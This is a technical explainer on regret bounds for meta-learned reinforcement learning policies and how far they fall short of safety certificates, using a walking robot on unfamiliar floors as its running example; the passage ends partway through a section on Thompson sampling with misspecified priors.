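# Regret guarantees for meta-learned policies on new tasks

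## Meta-learning, regret and what a safety certificate must say

Meta-learning uses experience from many learning problems to learn the next one faster. In reinforcement learning, where an agent acts and receives rewards, the usual goal is a policy (a rule that maps observations to actions) that can adjust to new conditions with little experience. Regret bounds, which come from the theory of online learning, limit how much the agent loses while it adjusts. Most of them limit lost performance rather than safety violations. A safety certificate would have to be checkable before deployment and bound the chance or size of a violation under stated conditions. Whether a regret bound can provide such a certificate depends on the details of the theorem.

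### A robot on a new floor

Suppose a walking robot practises in simulation on thousands of floors, each with its own friction, and then steps onto a real floor it has never walked on. Each floor is a task, a learning problem with its own dynamics, rewards and limits. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, give friction as an example of a quantity that varies continuously between tasks, so there are too many possible tasks to list. The meta-learner is the outer algorithm that learns from the practice floors. It supplies the initialization, which is the policy or set of parameters the robot starts with on the new floor. Adaptation is the change in the robot's behaviour that results from data gathered there.

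Meta-learning methods differ in where they store what they learn. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) distinguishes between methods that take a few gradient steps from a learned initialization and methods that infer a compact description of the task and feed it to the policy.

Real robots have faced similar versions of this problem. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot in simulation on friction coefficients from 0.05 to 4.5, then tested it in simulation on a slightly wider range, 0.04 to 6.0. One module uses the last half second of movement to estimate how the gait should change. With plastic over its feet, the real robot succeeded in 90% of runs on an oily plastic sheet. Kumar and colleagues say that training should cover every situation the robot will meet.

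In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a two-legged robot whose policy had trained on friction between 0.4 and 1.2 failed all five trials on an oiled floor, which was outside its training conditions. After adaptation, it passed all five. This is adaptation to one known target rather than meta-learning, but the difficulty is the same. Five passes are encouraging but too few to certify much, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a true failure rate of about 45%. Wider training did not solve the problem. In simulation, a policy trained on friction from 0.05 to 1.5 and on loads up to 20 kg settled into a crouch and walked on its knees, and Dai and colleagues counted every run as a failure.

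### Regret on one floor

Regret compares a learner with a benchmark, the comparator. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, uses the best fixed decision in hindsight. If θᵢ is the learner's decision in round i, ℓᵢ the loss function for that round and m the number of rounds, then on a given sequence of losses

Regret = Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θᵢ) − min over θ of Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ).

In a simplified example, the robot crosses five stretches of floor. It sets its gait for a particular friction value before each stretch, and its loss is the absolute difference between that value and the actual friction.

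| Stretch | Actual friction | Robot's setting | Robot's loss | Loss of a fixed 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | | | 0.8 | 0.2 |

No fixed setting does better than 0.3, so the regret is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the robot had started at 0.4 and moved to 0.3 from the second stretch on, its regret would have been 0.1. The better initialization would therefore have reduced regret by 0.5.

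Hazan takes the worst case over all the loss sequences that an adversary could choose. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) points out that the adversary need not be malicious, since the losses may come from a probability distribution. A learner does well if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For instance, if regret after m rounds is √m, it is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average excess loss per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. But the bound limits only the total, so the robot may incur all of the excess in its first few steps, when it knows least about the floor.

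The framework also needs bounded losses. Otherwise, as Hazan explains, an adversary could make the first loss so large that the learner never recovers. A fall that destroys a robot's hardware is close to the case this assumption rules out.

A policy can have low regret and still fail often, because the comparator may fail too. In simulation, Kumar and colleagues compared their adaptive robot with an expert policy that had access to the true friction, load and other hidden quantities. The expert succeeded in 76.2% of episodes and the robot in 73.5%. These are success rates rather than regret in the formal sense, but they illustrate the same point, since the robot came within 2.7 percentage points of the expert and still failed in more than a quarter of episodes.

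### Regret across floors

With several floors, we must decide whether the comparator may change its setting between them. Suppose the robot now walks five stretches of a second floor, where friction is always 0.9. If the comparator must keep one setting for all ten stretches, its lowest possible loss is 3.0. A robot that keeps its setting at 0.65 throughout also loses 3.0, so it has zero regret even though its setting is wrong on every stretch.

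If the comparator may use 0.3 on the first floor and 0.9 on the second, its loss drops to 0.2, and the same robot has a total regret of 2.8, or 1.4 per floor. This per-floor figure is the task-averaged regret of Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019), in *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*. For T tasks with m rounds each,

Task-averaged regret = (1/T) Σₜ [ Σᵢ ℓₜ,ᵢ(θₜ,ᵢ) − min over θ of Σᵢ ℓₜ,ᵢ(θ) ].

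The comparator stays fixed within a task and changes between tasks. Khodak and colleagues considered using the best single initialization in hindsight as the benchmark, but rejected it because an initialization is only a means to good performance within each task. If even the best initialization leads to poor walking, a learner could match it and still walk poorly. Under their stricter comparator, more practice floors cannot drive task-averaged regret to zero, because each new floor can force some new loss. A bound can show that the regret grows slowly in m and shrinks when the tasks are alike.

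### Convex losses and distances between tasks

Many of these results assume convex losses. A function f is convex if, for any two settings x and y and any λ between 0 and 1,

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y).

The value of a convex loss at a weighted average of two settings is never more than the same weighted average of their losses. Such a function has no local minimum worse than its best value, so small downhill steps lead towards a best setting. The toy loss above is convex, but the loss of a neural-network policy is generally not convex in the network's weights. For such a policy, a theorem about convex losses explains why a method works but does not provide a guarantee for the robot.

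"Alike" also needs a definition. Khodak and colleagues measure task similarity by how close together the tasks' best solutions lie. In the toy example the best settings are 0.3 and 0.9, and each lies 0.3 from the midpoint, 0.6. Other results compare probability distributions, for which two measures are common. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions p and q give to the same event:

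TV(p, q) = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|.

If a foot slips with probability 0.05 on a practice floor and 0.5 on the new one, the total variation distance is 0.45. KL divergence instead weighs the ratio of the probabilities:

KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

KL divergence is asymmetric. If p is the new floor and q is the practice floor, KL(p‖q) is 0.83 and KL(q‖p) is 0.49. If the foot never slipped in practice and slips half the time now, the total variation distance is only 0.5, but KL(p‖q) is infinite, and a bound that contains it guarantees nothing.

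Ni and Kamgarpour measure the distance between two tasks by the largest difference in their rewards, constraints, starting conditions or transition probabilities across all states and actions. They use total variation to compare the probabilities. Two floors that differ only in one oily corner are far apart by this measure, even if the robot seldom goes there.

### Constraints, and when they must hold

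The standard way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem with a reward to maximize and limits on expected cost. In the form that Ni and Kamgarpour use, each action in each state earns a reward r and a constraint score c, which is negative when the behaviour breaks a limit. The agent looks for a policy π that

maximizes V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≥ 0,

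where V_r and V_c are the expected sums of r and c over time, with later steps discounted. A policy that meets the constraint is feasible. If it has V_c(π) ≥ ξ for some positive ξ, it has a safety margin of ξ.

Because the constraint applies only to the expected score, a policy can satisfy it and still fail regularly. Suppose a gait has a total constraint score of +1 on 95 walks out of 100 and −10 on the five walks in which the robot falls. Its mean score is 0.45, so it is comfortably feasible even though the robot falls on one walk in twenty. Li and colleagues object to the CMDP formulation for this reason. They require the constraint to hold, with high probability, at every state the agent visits. They use the robot's physical state and its belief about the task to compute the probability that it never enters an unsafe state, so the same stride can be safe if the floor is probably dry and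 unsafe if it is probably oiled.

An algorithm may return a safe policy only after a period of unsafe trial and error. Safe exploration is the stronger requirement that every policy the robot executes during adaptation, including the first, satisfies the constraints. Dai and colleagues obtained a final policy that passed every trial on oil, but they needed about 30 minutes of real walking data from 20 different policies. They picked policies that they considered controllable and did the remaining training inside a learned model of the robot. But those policies came from the same kind of pre-training as the one that failed every trial on oil, so some falls seem likely, and Dai and colleagues leave safe data collection to future work. Kumar and colleagues had warned that even three to five minutes of data might be infeasible to collect on difficult ground, because a robot without a good policy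 would keep falling and damage itself.

### Three strengths of guarantee

For any one floor, a bound on task-averaged regret is the weakest guarantee in this literature. If nineteen floors have zero regret and one has a regret of 4, the average is only 0.2. Without a further argument that limits regret on the worst floor, we can't infer from the average how large the regret is on the robot's current floor.

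One step up is a guarantee in expectation for a random new task. Khodak and colleagues derive one from task-averaged regret, for convex losses between 0 and 1 and tasks drawn independently from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on a new task exceeds that of the task's best setting by at most

(task-averaged regret)/m + √((8/T) ln(1/δ)).

The square-root term shrinks slowly. For δ = 0.05, it is 0.49 after 100 training tasks, 0.15 after 1,000, and 0.01 after about 240,000. More importantly, the 95% confidence applies to the average over possible new floors, not to the robot's chance of doing well on the floor it gets. Good results on common dry floors can offset bad ones on rare oily floors.

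The strongest kind holds with high probability for the task at hand. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that every policy their algorithm executes on the new task is feasible with probability at least

1 − 26δ − 9δ ln C,

where C is the covering number, the number of reference tasks needed so that nearly every task from the distribution lies close to one of them. With δ = 0.001 and C = 100, this comes to about 93%. The result requires that the new task come from the training distribution, and that a single policy exist which is safe with margin ξ on all tasks.

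This is much closer to a certificate, but two gaps remain. Feasibility still refers to expected cost, so an occasional fall does not contradict the theorem. The 93% probability is taken over the random choice of floor as well as the randomness in training and testing. Part of the remaining 7% accounts for unusual floors that resemble no reference task, so someone who knows the robot is on such a floor cannot rely on the 93%.

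### Four questions to ask of any bound

1. What is the comparator? It may be one setting for all tasks, the best setting for each task, or the best policy that also respects the constraints. Ni and Kamgarpour use the constrained optimum and count only the rounds in which the agent earns less than it, so that reward gained by breaking a limit cannot cancel earlier losses.

2. What is averaged? Averaging over rounds can hide early falls, averaging over walks can hide rare ones, and averaging over tasks can hide an entire floor on which the robot cannot cope.

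3. Which distance is used? Two floors may have the same best gait and so count as identical by their best solutions, while a small error is harmless on one and causes a fall on the other. Conversely, a worst-case distance between dynamics may be large because of states that the robot never reaches.

4. What must be known about the new task before deployment? A typical condition is that the task comes from the training distribution, or lies within a stated distance of it, and someone has to verify this without first letting the robot fall. Measurement can mislead. In one of the simulations by Dai and colleagues, the floor had a friction coefficient of 0.25, and a standard method for identifying physical parameters estimated it at 0.89 from the recorded movements. An operator who trusted that estimate would have concluded that the floor lay comfortably inside the training range of 0.4 to 1.2.

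## Proofs about regret averaged over a sequence of tasks

Proofs about task-averaged regret begin with a single task. Gradient descent has higher regret on a task when it starts farther from the task's best setting. The meta-learner is designed to keep that distance small on average, but it can still be large for an unusual task, so the guarantee gives such a task little protection.

### Gradient descent on one task

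Online gradient descent starts at the initialization φ and takes a small step downhill after each round. If gᵢ is the gradient (the slope) of the loss in round i and η is the step size, the update is

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − ηgᵢ.

Let θ* be the best fixed setting for the task in hindsight. Expanding the squared distance to θ* gives

‖θᵢ₊₁ − θ*‖² = ‖θᵢ − θ*‖² − 2η gᵢ·(θᵢ − θ*) + η²‖gᵢ‖².

If the loss is convex, the excess loss in round i is at most gᵢ·(θᵢ − θ*). A round with a large excess loss must therefore bring the learner closer to θ*, apart from the small error η²‖gᵢ‖². Since the learner has only a limited distance to cover, the total excess is limited too. Summing over m rounds, and assuming that no gradient is longer than G, we get

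Regret ≤ ‖θ* − φ‖²/(2η) + ηG²m/2.

Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods*, use a standard version with the second term doubled, which also holds for a related family of algorithms:

U(φ, η) = ‖θ* − φ‖²/(2η) + ηG²m.

The first term is the regret due to the distance between φ and θ*, and it shrinks as the step size η grows. The second is the regret from adjusting too much to single rounds, and it grows with η. For a task at distance V, the sum is smallest when η = V/(G√(2m)), which gives U = √2·GV√m. With G = 1, m = 100 and V = 1, the step size is about 0.071 and the bound is about 14.

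### The bound as a loss for the meta-learner

Once a task is over and θ* is known, U is an explicit function of the initialization φ and the step size η. Khodak et al. treat this function as the meta-learner's loss, an approach they call Average Regret-Upper-Bound Analysis (ARUBA). Regret on each task is at most U, so a meta-learner that keeps the average of U low also keeps task-averaged regret low.

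For one fixed φ and η, the average over T tasks is

(1/(2η)) · (1/T) Σₜ ‖θₜ* − φ‖² + ηG²m.

The best φ is the mean of the tasks' optima. If V² is the mean squared distance of the optima from that mean, the best η again gives a bound of √2·GV√m. Some of the theorems define V² as half this quantity, which changes the constant from √2 to 2. A learner that treats every task separately has regret on the order of GD√m, where D is the size of the whole parameter space, so meta-learning helps when V is much smaller than D.

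The meta-learner does not know the mean in advance, but it can start each task from the mean of the optima so far. After t tasks, a new optimum moves this mean by only 1/t of the gap between them, so the starting point settles quickly. If no gap exceeds D, a few lines of algebra give

Task-averaged regret ≤ √2·GV√m + D²(1 + ln T)/(ηT).

Khodak and colleagues split the regret the same way in their earlier paper. In the example, with D = 10, the second term is about 79 after 100 tasks, 11 after 1,000 and 1.4 after 10,000. So the meta-learner needs about a thousand tasks before the regret from finding the initialization drops below the 14 that it incurs anyway.

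This rule also requires the exact optimum of every past task. The earlier paper shows that the learner's final setting on each task can replace it if the loss grows at least quadratically with distance from its minimum. Otherwise, a setting could have nearly the lowest loss and still lie far from θ*, and averaging such settings would be of little use to the meta-learner. The substitution adds an error that shrinks only as m^(−1/6). Ignoring constants, this is 0.46 for m = 100 rounds per task and 0.1 for m = 1,000,000.

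### Learning the step size

The tuned step size depends on V, which is also unknown. In the earlier paper, the meta-learner starts with a low guess and raises it whenever a task lies farther away than the guess allows. The resulting bound depends on D*, the largest distance between any two optima, so a single outlying task can raise the bound for every task.

ARUBA learns the step size from the bounds themselves. Write η = v/(G√m), so that v is a guess at the spread, and let Δₜ be half the squared distance from the initialization to the optimum of task t. The bound for the task becomes

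(Δₜ/v + v) · G√m.

This is an online learning problem with a single unknown, v. It is awkward because the best v is zero for a task whose optimum coincides with the initialization, but the loss for any other task grows without bound as v approaches zero. Khodak and colleagues therefore add a small constant ε² to every Δₜ, with ε = T^(−1/4), which treats every task's optimum as at least slightly away from the initialization. The meta-learner then weights each candidate v by the exponential of minus its total past loss and uses the weighted average. A simpler rule sets v² to the average of Δₜ + ε² over the tasks so far, but it learns slightly more slowly.

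To combine the two learners, the proof makes two substitutions. It first replaces the changing guesses vₜ with the best fixed v, at the cost of the step-size learner's regret. With v fixed, the bounds depend on the initialization only through Δₜ, so the proof can replace the changing initializations with the mean of the optima, at the cost of the other learner's regret. What remains is the average of Δₜ/v + v, which is smallest when v equals the spread. Up to constants and logarithms, the task-averaged regret is at most

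( min{ (1 + 1/V)/√T, 1/T^(1/4) } + V ) · √m.

For a fixed V, the part that depends on T falls like 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many tasks.

### What no algorithm can improve on

More practice cannot remove the V√m term. Khodak and colleagues consider an adversary who must keep all the tasks' optima inside a ball of diameter D*, in a space of at least three dimensions. They prove that the adversary can still force a task-averaged regret of at least

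GD*√m/4,

whatever the algorithm does and however many tasks it has seen. In a ball of diameter 2, no optimum lies more than 1 from the centre, so the upper bound is the 14 of the example and the lower bound is 5. Both grow in the same way with G, distance and m, and they differ by less than a factor of three.

The lower bound also limits how much meta-learning can improve on simpler methods. Suppose a crude method starts each task from the best setting of the previous one. Two optima in this ball are at most 2 apart, so with a suitable step size its bound is at most 28, only twice that of the careful method. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a constant factor matters when a task has few rounds. In their experiments with 812 text-classification tasks, starting from the average did much better than the crude method when m was small.

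### One distant task among a hundred

Suppose 99 tasks have their optima at distance 1 from the initialization and one task has its optimum at distance 10. With the step size tuned for distance 1, the bound for the distant task is 100/(2 × 0.0707) + 0.0707 × 100, or about 714. A step size tuned for distance 10 would give a bound of 141. The average bound over all 100 tasks, however, rises only from 14 to about 21.

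| Step size tuned for | Step size | Bound, ordinary task | Bound, distant task | Average over 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 1 | 0.071 | 14 | 714 | 21 |
| Lowest average | 0.100 | 15 | 511 | 20 |
| Distance 10 | 0.707 | 71 | 141 | 72 |

A meta-learner that minimizes the average will choose the middle row. Lowering the distant task's bound to 141 would make the bounds on the 99 ordinary tasks nearly five times as high. ARUBA's dependence on V instead of D* improves the average bound but worsens the bound for a distant task like this one.

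The algorithm's actual regret can be nearly as large as the bound of 714. Suppose the learner starts at 0 and the loss falls by 1 for every unit it moves towards 10, the end of the range of settings. Practice has taught it to take steps of 0.071, so it covers only 7 of the 10 units in 100 rounds. Its excess loss is 10 in the first round and still 3 in the last, and its regret is about 650. A learner that had prepared for the full range would take steps of 0.707, reach 10 after 15 steps, and have a regret of about 76.

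A refinement of ARUBA could make the problem worse. It learns a separate step size for each parameter, with larger steps for parameters whose best values varied between past tasks. This helps when new tasks vary in the same ways. But if a new floor requires changing a parameter whose best value hardly varied between past tasks, the learner will change it very slowly.

The same reasoning applies if U bounds constraint violations instead of lost performance.

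### Environments that drift

The mean of past optima is a poor starting point if the optima keep moving. If they drift steadily from 0 to 10 over 1,000 tasks, with a scatter of 1 around the trend, their spread around one fixed point is about 3.1, and the tuned bound rises from 14 to 43.

Khodak and colleagues handle drift by comparing the meta-learner with a moving reference point ψₜ. They measure the spread around ψₜ and charge for the distance that ψₜ travels, P = Σₜ ‖ψₜ − ψₜ₋₁‖. The meta-learner no longer averages all past optima. After each task it takes a gradient step from its current initialization towards the latest optimum. Apart from constants and logarithms, drift adds

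min{ (1 + P)/(VT), √((1 + P)/T) } · √m

to the average regret. In the example P is 10 and the addition is only about 0.2, so the bound returns to roughly 14 plus the usual cost of learning. The reference points appear only in the analysis, so the meta-learner does not need to know them. If the optima jump about by a fixed distance on every task, however, P grows in proportion to T and the moving comparator gains nothing.

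P also does not reflect whether tasks change slowly or suddenly. A single jump of 10 has the same path length as a drift of 0.01 per task over 1,000 tasks, so both add the same amount to the theorem's bound. After a jump, though, the next task lies at distance 10 from the initialization, like the distant task in the previous example. A robot that moves from dry floors to oily ones would incur almost all of the added regret on its first oily floor.

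### From past tasks to a new one

All these bounds concern tasks the learner has already been through. Online-to-batch conversion turns them into a bound on expected loss for a new task, which is how Khodak and colleagues reached their guarantee for a random new floor.

The argument starts with a single task whose rounds are independent draws from one distribution. The setting θᵢ depends only on the rounds before i, so its expected loss in round i equals its expected loss in any future round. Because the loss is convex, the average of all m settings has an expected loss no higher than the mean of their expected losses. The expected loss of this averaged setting therefore exceeds that of θ* by at most the expected regret divided by m.

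The same argument applies to whole tasks. The initialization and step size for task t depend only on earlier tasks, so if the tasks are independent draws, the result on task t is an unbiased estimate of their expected performance on a new task. The average over T tasks differs from its expected value by an error that shrinks like 1/√T.

When tasks are not independent, they provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. Suppose a robot practises on 1,000 floors from ten buildings, and all floors within a building are identical. Only ten draws are independent, which raises the error term in the guarantee from 0.15 to 1.55 at 95% confidence. If losses lie between 0 and 1, an error term that large leaves no guarantee. The conversion also gives no guarantee for a new floor from a different distribution.

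Khodak and colleagues later reduced the error term to the order of 1/√(mT). Regret on a task can be as large as m, but the bound U never exceeds a fixed multiple of √m, so U varies less from task to task. If that multiple is 1, the error term for 1,000 tasks of 100 rounds falls from 0.15 to 0.015.

Even so, the result remains an average over tasks. For some losses, including those of linear regression, the same paper has a bound that holds with high probability over the data from the new task, but it still averages over which task arrives. If one floor in a hundred is like the distant task above, the average bound on excess loss is 0.21 per round, while on that floor the bound is 7.1 and the actual excess can be 6.5. (Rescaling the losses to lie between 0 and 1 shrinks all three in proportion.)

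### Losses that jump

Some losses are neither convex nor continuous. *Learning-to-learn non-convex piecewise-Lipschitz functions* (Balcan, Khodak and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a knapsack with capacity 2 and three items. Two have value 0.99 and weight 1, and the third has value 1.01 and weight 1.01. A simple heuristic packs items in order of value divided by weight to the power ρ. With ρ = 1 it takes the third item and has no room for another, so the total value is 1.01. With ρ = 3 it takes the other two, for a total of 1.98. The total jumps as ρ passes about 2 and is constant on either side, so its gradient is no help in choosing ρ.

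No algorithm can guarantee low regret on such losses in general, because an adversary could keep placing jumps around the best setting. Balcan and colleagues therefore assume dispersion, which means jumps from different rounds do not cluster. More exactly, for any distance ε of at least m^(−β), only about εm of the m losses may jump between two settings ε apart.

Instead of a single setting, the learner keeps a weight on every possible setting. In each round it draws a setting with probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies every weight by e^(−λ × loss), where λ is the step size. The initialization is now a distribution of weights. If Z is the share of the initial weight that lies within m^(−β) of the task's best setting, the expected regret is at most

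mλ + ln(1/Z)/λ + (a dispersion term of order m^(1−β)).

The meta-learner tries to put the initial weight where the optima of past tasks lay. Task similarity V² is the average of ln(1/Z) under the best possible initialization. After many tasks, the average regret approaches 2V√m plus the dispersion term. Similar tasks can't reduce the dispersion term, since Balcan and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order even when all the optima lie in a small ball. In their applications β is 1/2, so this term is of order √m however similar the tasks are.

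The bound is weak for an outlying task here too. Suppose 99% of tasks share one best setting and 1% share another, far from the first. The best initialization puts weight 0.99 near the common setting and 0.01 near the rare one, and V² is the binary entropy of this split, 0.056. (Balcan and colleagues print this value as V, but by their definition it is V².) For m = 100, the average bound without the dispersion term is 4.7. For a rare task, the same step size gives 197, which is vacuous because losses between 0 and 1 cannot add up to more than 100. Even with a step size tuned for the rare task, the bound is 43. If the settings form an interval of length 1 and β is 1/2, a learner that spread its initial weight evenly would have a bound of 25.

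Another obstacle is that one term in the bound increases exponentially with the number of parameters, d, although it shrinks as the number of tasks, T, grows. Guan and Xiong (2024), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Non-Convex Online-Within-Online Meta Learning*, write this term as m^(d/2)/T^(1/4) and replace it with 1/T^(1/2−α), where α lies between 0 and 1/2. The new term does not contain d, but the number of tasks required still grows exponentially with d. Their proof sets a mixing weight to m^(βd)/T^α, and this weight cannot exceed 1, so T must be larger than m^(2βd). With m = 100 and β = 1/2, that means more than 100 tasks for one parameter and more than 10²⁰ for ten.

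Guan and Xiong also prove a faster rate for any bounded loss, with no condition on its jumps. But their result compares the learner with the distribution it ends up with on each task rather than the best setting, so a learner that never finds a good gait could still have low regret. The constants are also large when the tasks are similar, because the bound contains D⁷/(4B⁶), where B² is the smallest KL divergence between a task's final and initial distributions and D² is the largest. If D² is 1 and B² is 0.1, this factor is 250.

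### Seeing only the outcome of the chosen action

The results so far assume that the learner sees the whole loss function, or at least its gradient, after each round. But a robot that tries one gait learns only how that gait performed. Theorists call this bandit feedback, after slot machines, and call the available actions arms.

Khodak, Osadchiy and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learning Adversarial Bandit Algorithms*, extend ARUBA to this setting without any assumption about how the losses arise. The learner picks arms at random and estimates each loss by dividing the observed value by (roughly) the probability of having picked that arm. For a fixed set of d arms, their measure of task similarity is the entropy of the best arms across tasks. The entropy is low when a few arms are best on nearly all tasks, and high when every arm is best about equally often. After many tasks, the average regret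 approaches at most

min over β of 2√(H_β d^β m/β),

where H_β is a version of entropy with an adjustable parameter β between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the β of dispersion). With 100 arms and 10,000 rounds per task, this is about 680 if two arms are each best on half of the tasks. If all 100 arms are best equally often, it is about 3,700.

With bandit feedback, the learner doesn't know for certain which arm was best on a past task, so this bound uses the entropy of the estimated best arms, and noise can make that much higher than the true entropy. To replace it with the true entropy, Khodak and colleagues assume that the best arm beats the second best by an average of at least δ per round. The number of rounds per task must then be at least

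75 (d/δ²) ln(d/δ²).

For ten arms and a gap of 0.1, that is about 518,000 rounds, far too many to count as quick adaptation. The proof also requires the learner to keep trying every arm with some minimum probability, even if one of the arms is a gait that makes a robot fall.

The 2023 paper shows that its entropy measure is robust to outlying tasks, but again only on average. If a small number of arms are best on all but about √T of the T tasks, the average regret has the same limit as it would without the exceptions. With 100 arms, the average regret added by the exceptions shrinks like T^(−0.054), so reducing it tenfold takes more than 10¹⁸ times as many tasks. The exceptional tasks get no separate guarantee. The method also covers bandit problems in which the actions are points in a convex set and the loss is linear, such as choosing a route through a network. In these problems, the similarity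 measure depends on the shape of the set.

### Similarity without nearby optima

The distance between two tasks' optima is often a poor measure of how similar the tasks are. *Meta-LinEXP3* (Li, Xu and Xie, 2026) studies bandits in which each action comes with a list of features, and the loss is a weighted sum of those features with hidden weights. If one task's average weights are ten times another's, the weights are far apart but the best policy is the same. Reversing the signs of the weights generally turns the best action into the worst. The paper therefore compares the directions of the weight vectors, and its algorithm ignores past tasks whose weights point the opposite way. Regret on each task grows like √m when the distribution of features is known. When the learner has to estimate the distribution, the leading term grows like m^(2/3). If earlier tasks do not help to predict later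 ones, total regret can still grow in proportion to the number of tasks, in which case the average regret per task does not keep falling.

In other problems, the optima may lie far apart but share a structure. *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression* (2025) contrasts this case with the usual online bounds, which assume convex losses with some regularity and tasks whose optima lie close together. *Beyond Task Diversity* (2025) gives a regret bound for linear bandits whose hidden parameters all lie in one k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. Once the learner has found the subspace, the main term for each task of m rounds is of order k√m instead of d√m, a twentyfold reduction when d = 100 and k = 5. This holds even for a task whose optimum is far from the others, provided that it lies in the subspace. The bound improves on separate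 learning only when m is much larger than d² (10,000 in this example) and the number of tasks is much larger than k√m.

*Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) applies the original approach to a new problem, in which a sender repeatedly decides what information to reveal to influence someone else's choice. The target is again a task-averaged regret that grows with the square root of m and shrinks as the tasks become more alike.

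### Why neural-network policies fall outside the theorems

None of these theorems covers a neural-network policy that adapts by gradient descent on its own experience. Even the one-task proof fails, because it uses convexity to show that a round with a large excess loss brings the learner closer to θ*. On a non-convex loss, a downhill step can lead away from θ* and towards a worse minimum, where the learner may stay for the rest of the task. The theorem for piecewise-Lipschitz losses does not assume convexity, but it needs a weight on every possible setting and a number of tasks that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which is in the thousands even for a small network.

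In a neural network, the distance between optima is also a poor measure of how similar two tasks are. If two hidden units swap places, along with their connections, the network behaves exactly as before but its parameters have changed. Two floors that require the same gait can therefore have best parameters that are far apart, and averaging two good networks can produce a bad one. The meta-learner cannot find θ* for each task either. Khodak and colleagues say that finding even a local optimum is infeasible in deep learning with many tasks.

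A more basic difficulty is that the comparator faces the same sequence of losses as the learner. A robot that falls in round 3 starts round 4 on the ground, whereas a better gait would have kept it upright. Regret computed from the losses as they occurred leaves out this difference and so understates the loss the fall caused.

Work on reinforcement learning has to assume some of these difficulties away. *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026), on restoring electricity to critical users after an outage, bounds the average gap between a meta-learned policy and the best policy for each task. Its theorem for the ideal case assumes knowledge of the optimal policy parameters for every task and the similarity of the tasks, which a robot on a new floor does not have.

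Methods suggested by the theory have had mixed results on neural networks. Khodak and colleagues added ARUBA's learned step sizes to Reptile, a method that repeatedly trains a network on one task and moves the initialization towards the result. In image classification with one example per class, this raised accuracy on the Mini-ImageNet benchmark from 49.97% to 50.73% but lowered it on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, from 89.43% to 86.67%. A variant that keeps adjusting the step sizes during the new task reached 89.66% on Omniglot. These accuracies are averages over many test tasks, so they do not measure how well the methods did on the most unusual ones.

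Even where the assumptions hold, V is hard to interpret without measurements. One reviewer of the ARUBA paper recommended acceptance but found the bounds hard to judge because the paper said too little about how V behaves (NeurIPS's published reviews of *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods*, 2019). The earlier paper does offer one measurement, from text-classification tasks with 32 examples each and a convex loss. The best parameters for these tasks all lay within a region of radius 0.32, inside a parameter space of radius 1. By the formula for the tuned bound, knowing that region in advance would cut regret to about a third of what a learner without practice would face.

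## Proofs for agents that start from a learned prior

A Bayesian learner starts each task with a prior, a probability distribution over the tasks it might face. The meta-learner estimates this prior from earlier tasks. The proofs compare probability distributions, so they don't require convex losses or optima that lie close together. They bound how much reward a learner loses when its prior is wrong, but only on average over tasks.

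### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a simple way to act on a prior. At each step, the learner draws a task at random from its current beliefs, takes the action that would be best in that task, and updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule.

Suppose that 90% of floors are dry and 10% are oily, and that a robot can take long or short strides.

| Chance of success | Dry floor | Oily floor |
|---|---|---|
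| Long stride | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Short stride | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With the correct prior, the robot's first stride is long with probability 0.9. If it slips, the probability of oil rises from 10% to 47%, because a slip on a long stride is eight times as likely on oil. A second such slip raises it to 88%. If the robot instead starts by believing that only 0.1% of floors are oily, one slip raises the probability to 0.8%, and oil becomes the more likely explanation only after four slips in a row.

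### The cost of a wrong prior

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound this cost. In their basic setting, a task is a single episode of H steps, and each action has an unknown mean reward. The mean rewards for each task come from a true prior P, but the learner uses another prior, P′. If the mean rewards of two actions in the same task never differ by more than B, the expected total reward of Thompson sampling with P′ differs from that of Thompson sampling with P by at most

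2H² · TV(P, P′) · B.

With B = 1, H = 10 and a total variation distance of 0.01, the bound is 2, while the largest possible difference is HB = 10. The bound reaches HB, and so becomes uninformative, when the distance reaches 1/(2H), which is 0.05 for 10 steps and 0.005 for 100.

The robot's two priors are 0.099 apart, so the bound is already useless for ten strides. The actual loss is much smaller. The wrong prior causes almost no loss on dry floors. On oily floors it causes a loss of at most 0.4 per stride, or 4 over ten strides, but only one floor in ten is oily, so the average loss over ten strides is at most about 0.4.

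The comparator, Thompson sampling, is also not optimal, even with the correct prior. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example with 16 possible tasks and 20 actions, four of which quickly identify the task but are never the best choice. Thompson sampling never tries those four because it only takes actions that might be best. A learner can therefore match Thompson sampling and still earn much less reward than one that looks ahead.

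### Why the horizon enters squared

The proof first shows that, at any step, the expected total variation distance between the two learners' posteriors (their updated beliefs) is at most twice the distance between their priors. In the example, a slip on a first long stride increases the distance from 0.099 to 0.46, but this happens only 17% of the time. A success reduces the distance to 0.02, so the average over both outcomes is still about 0.1.

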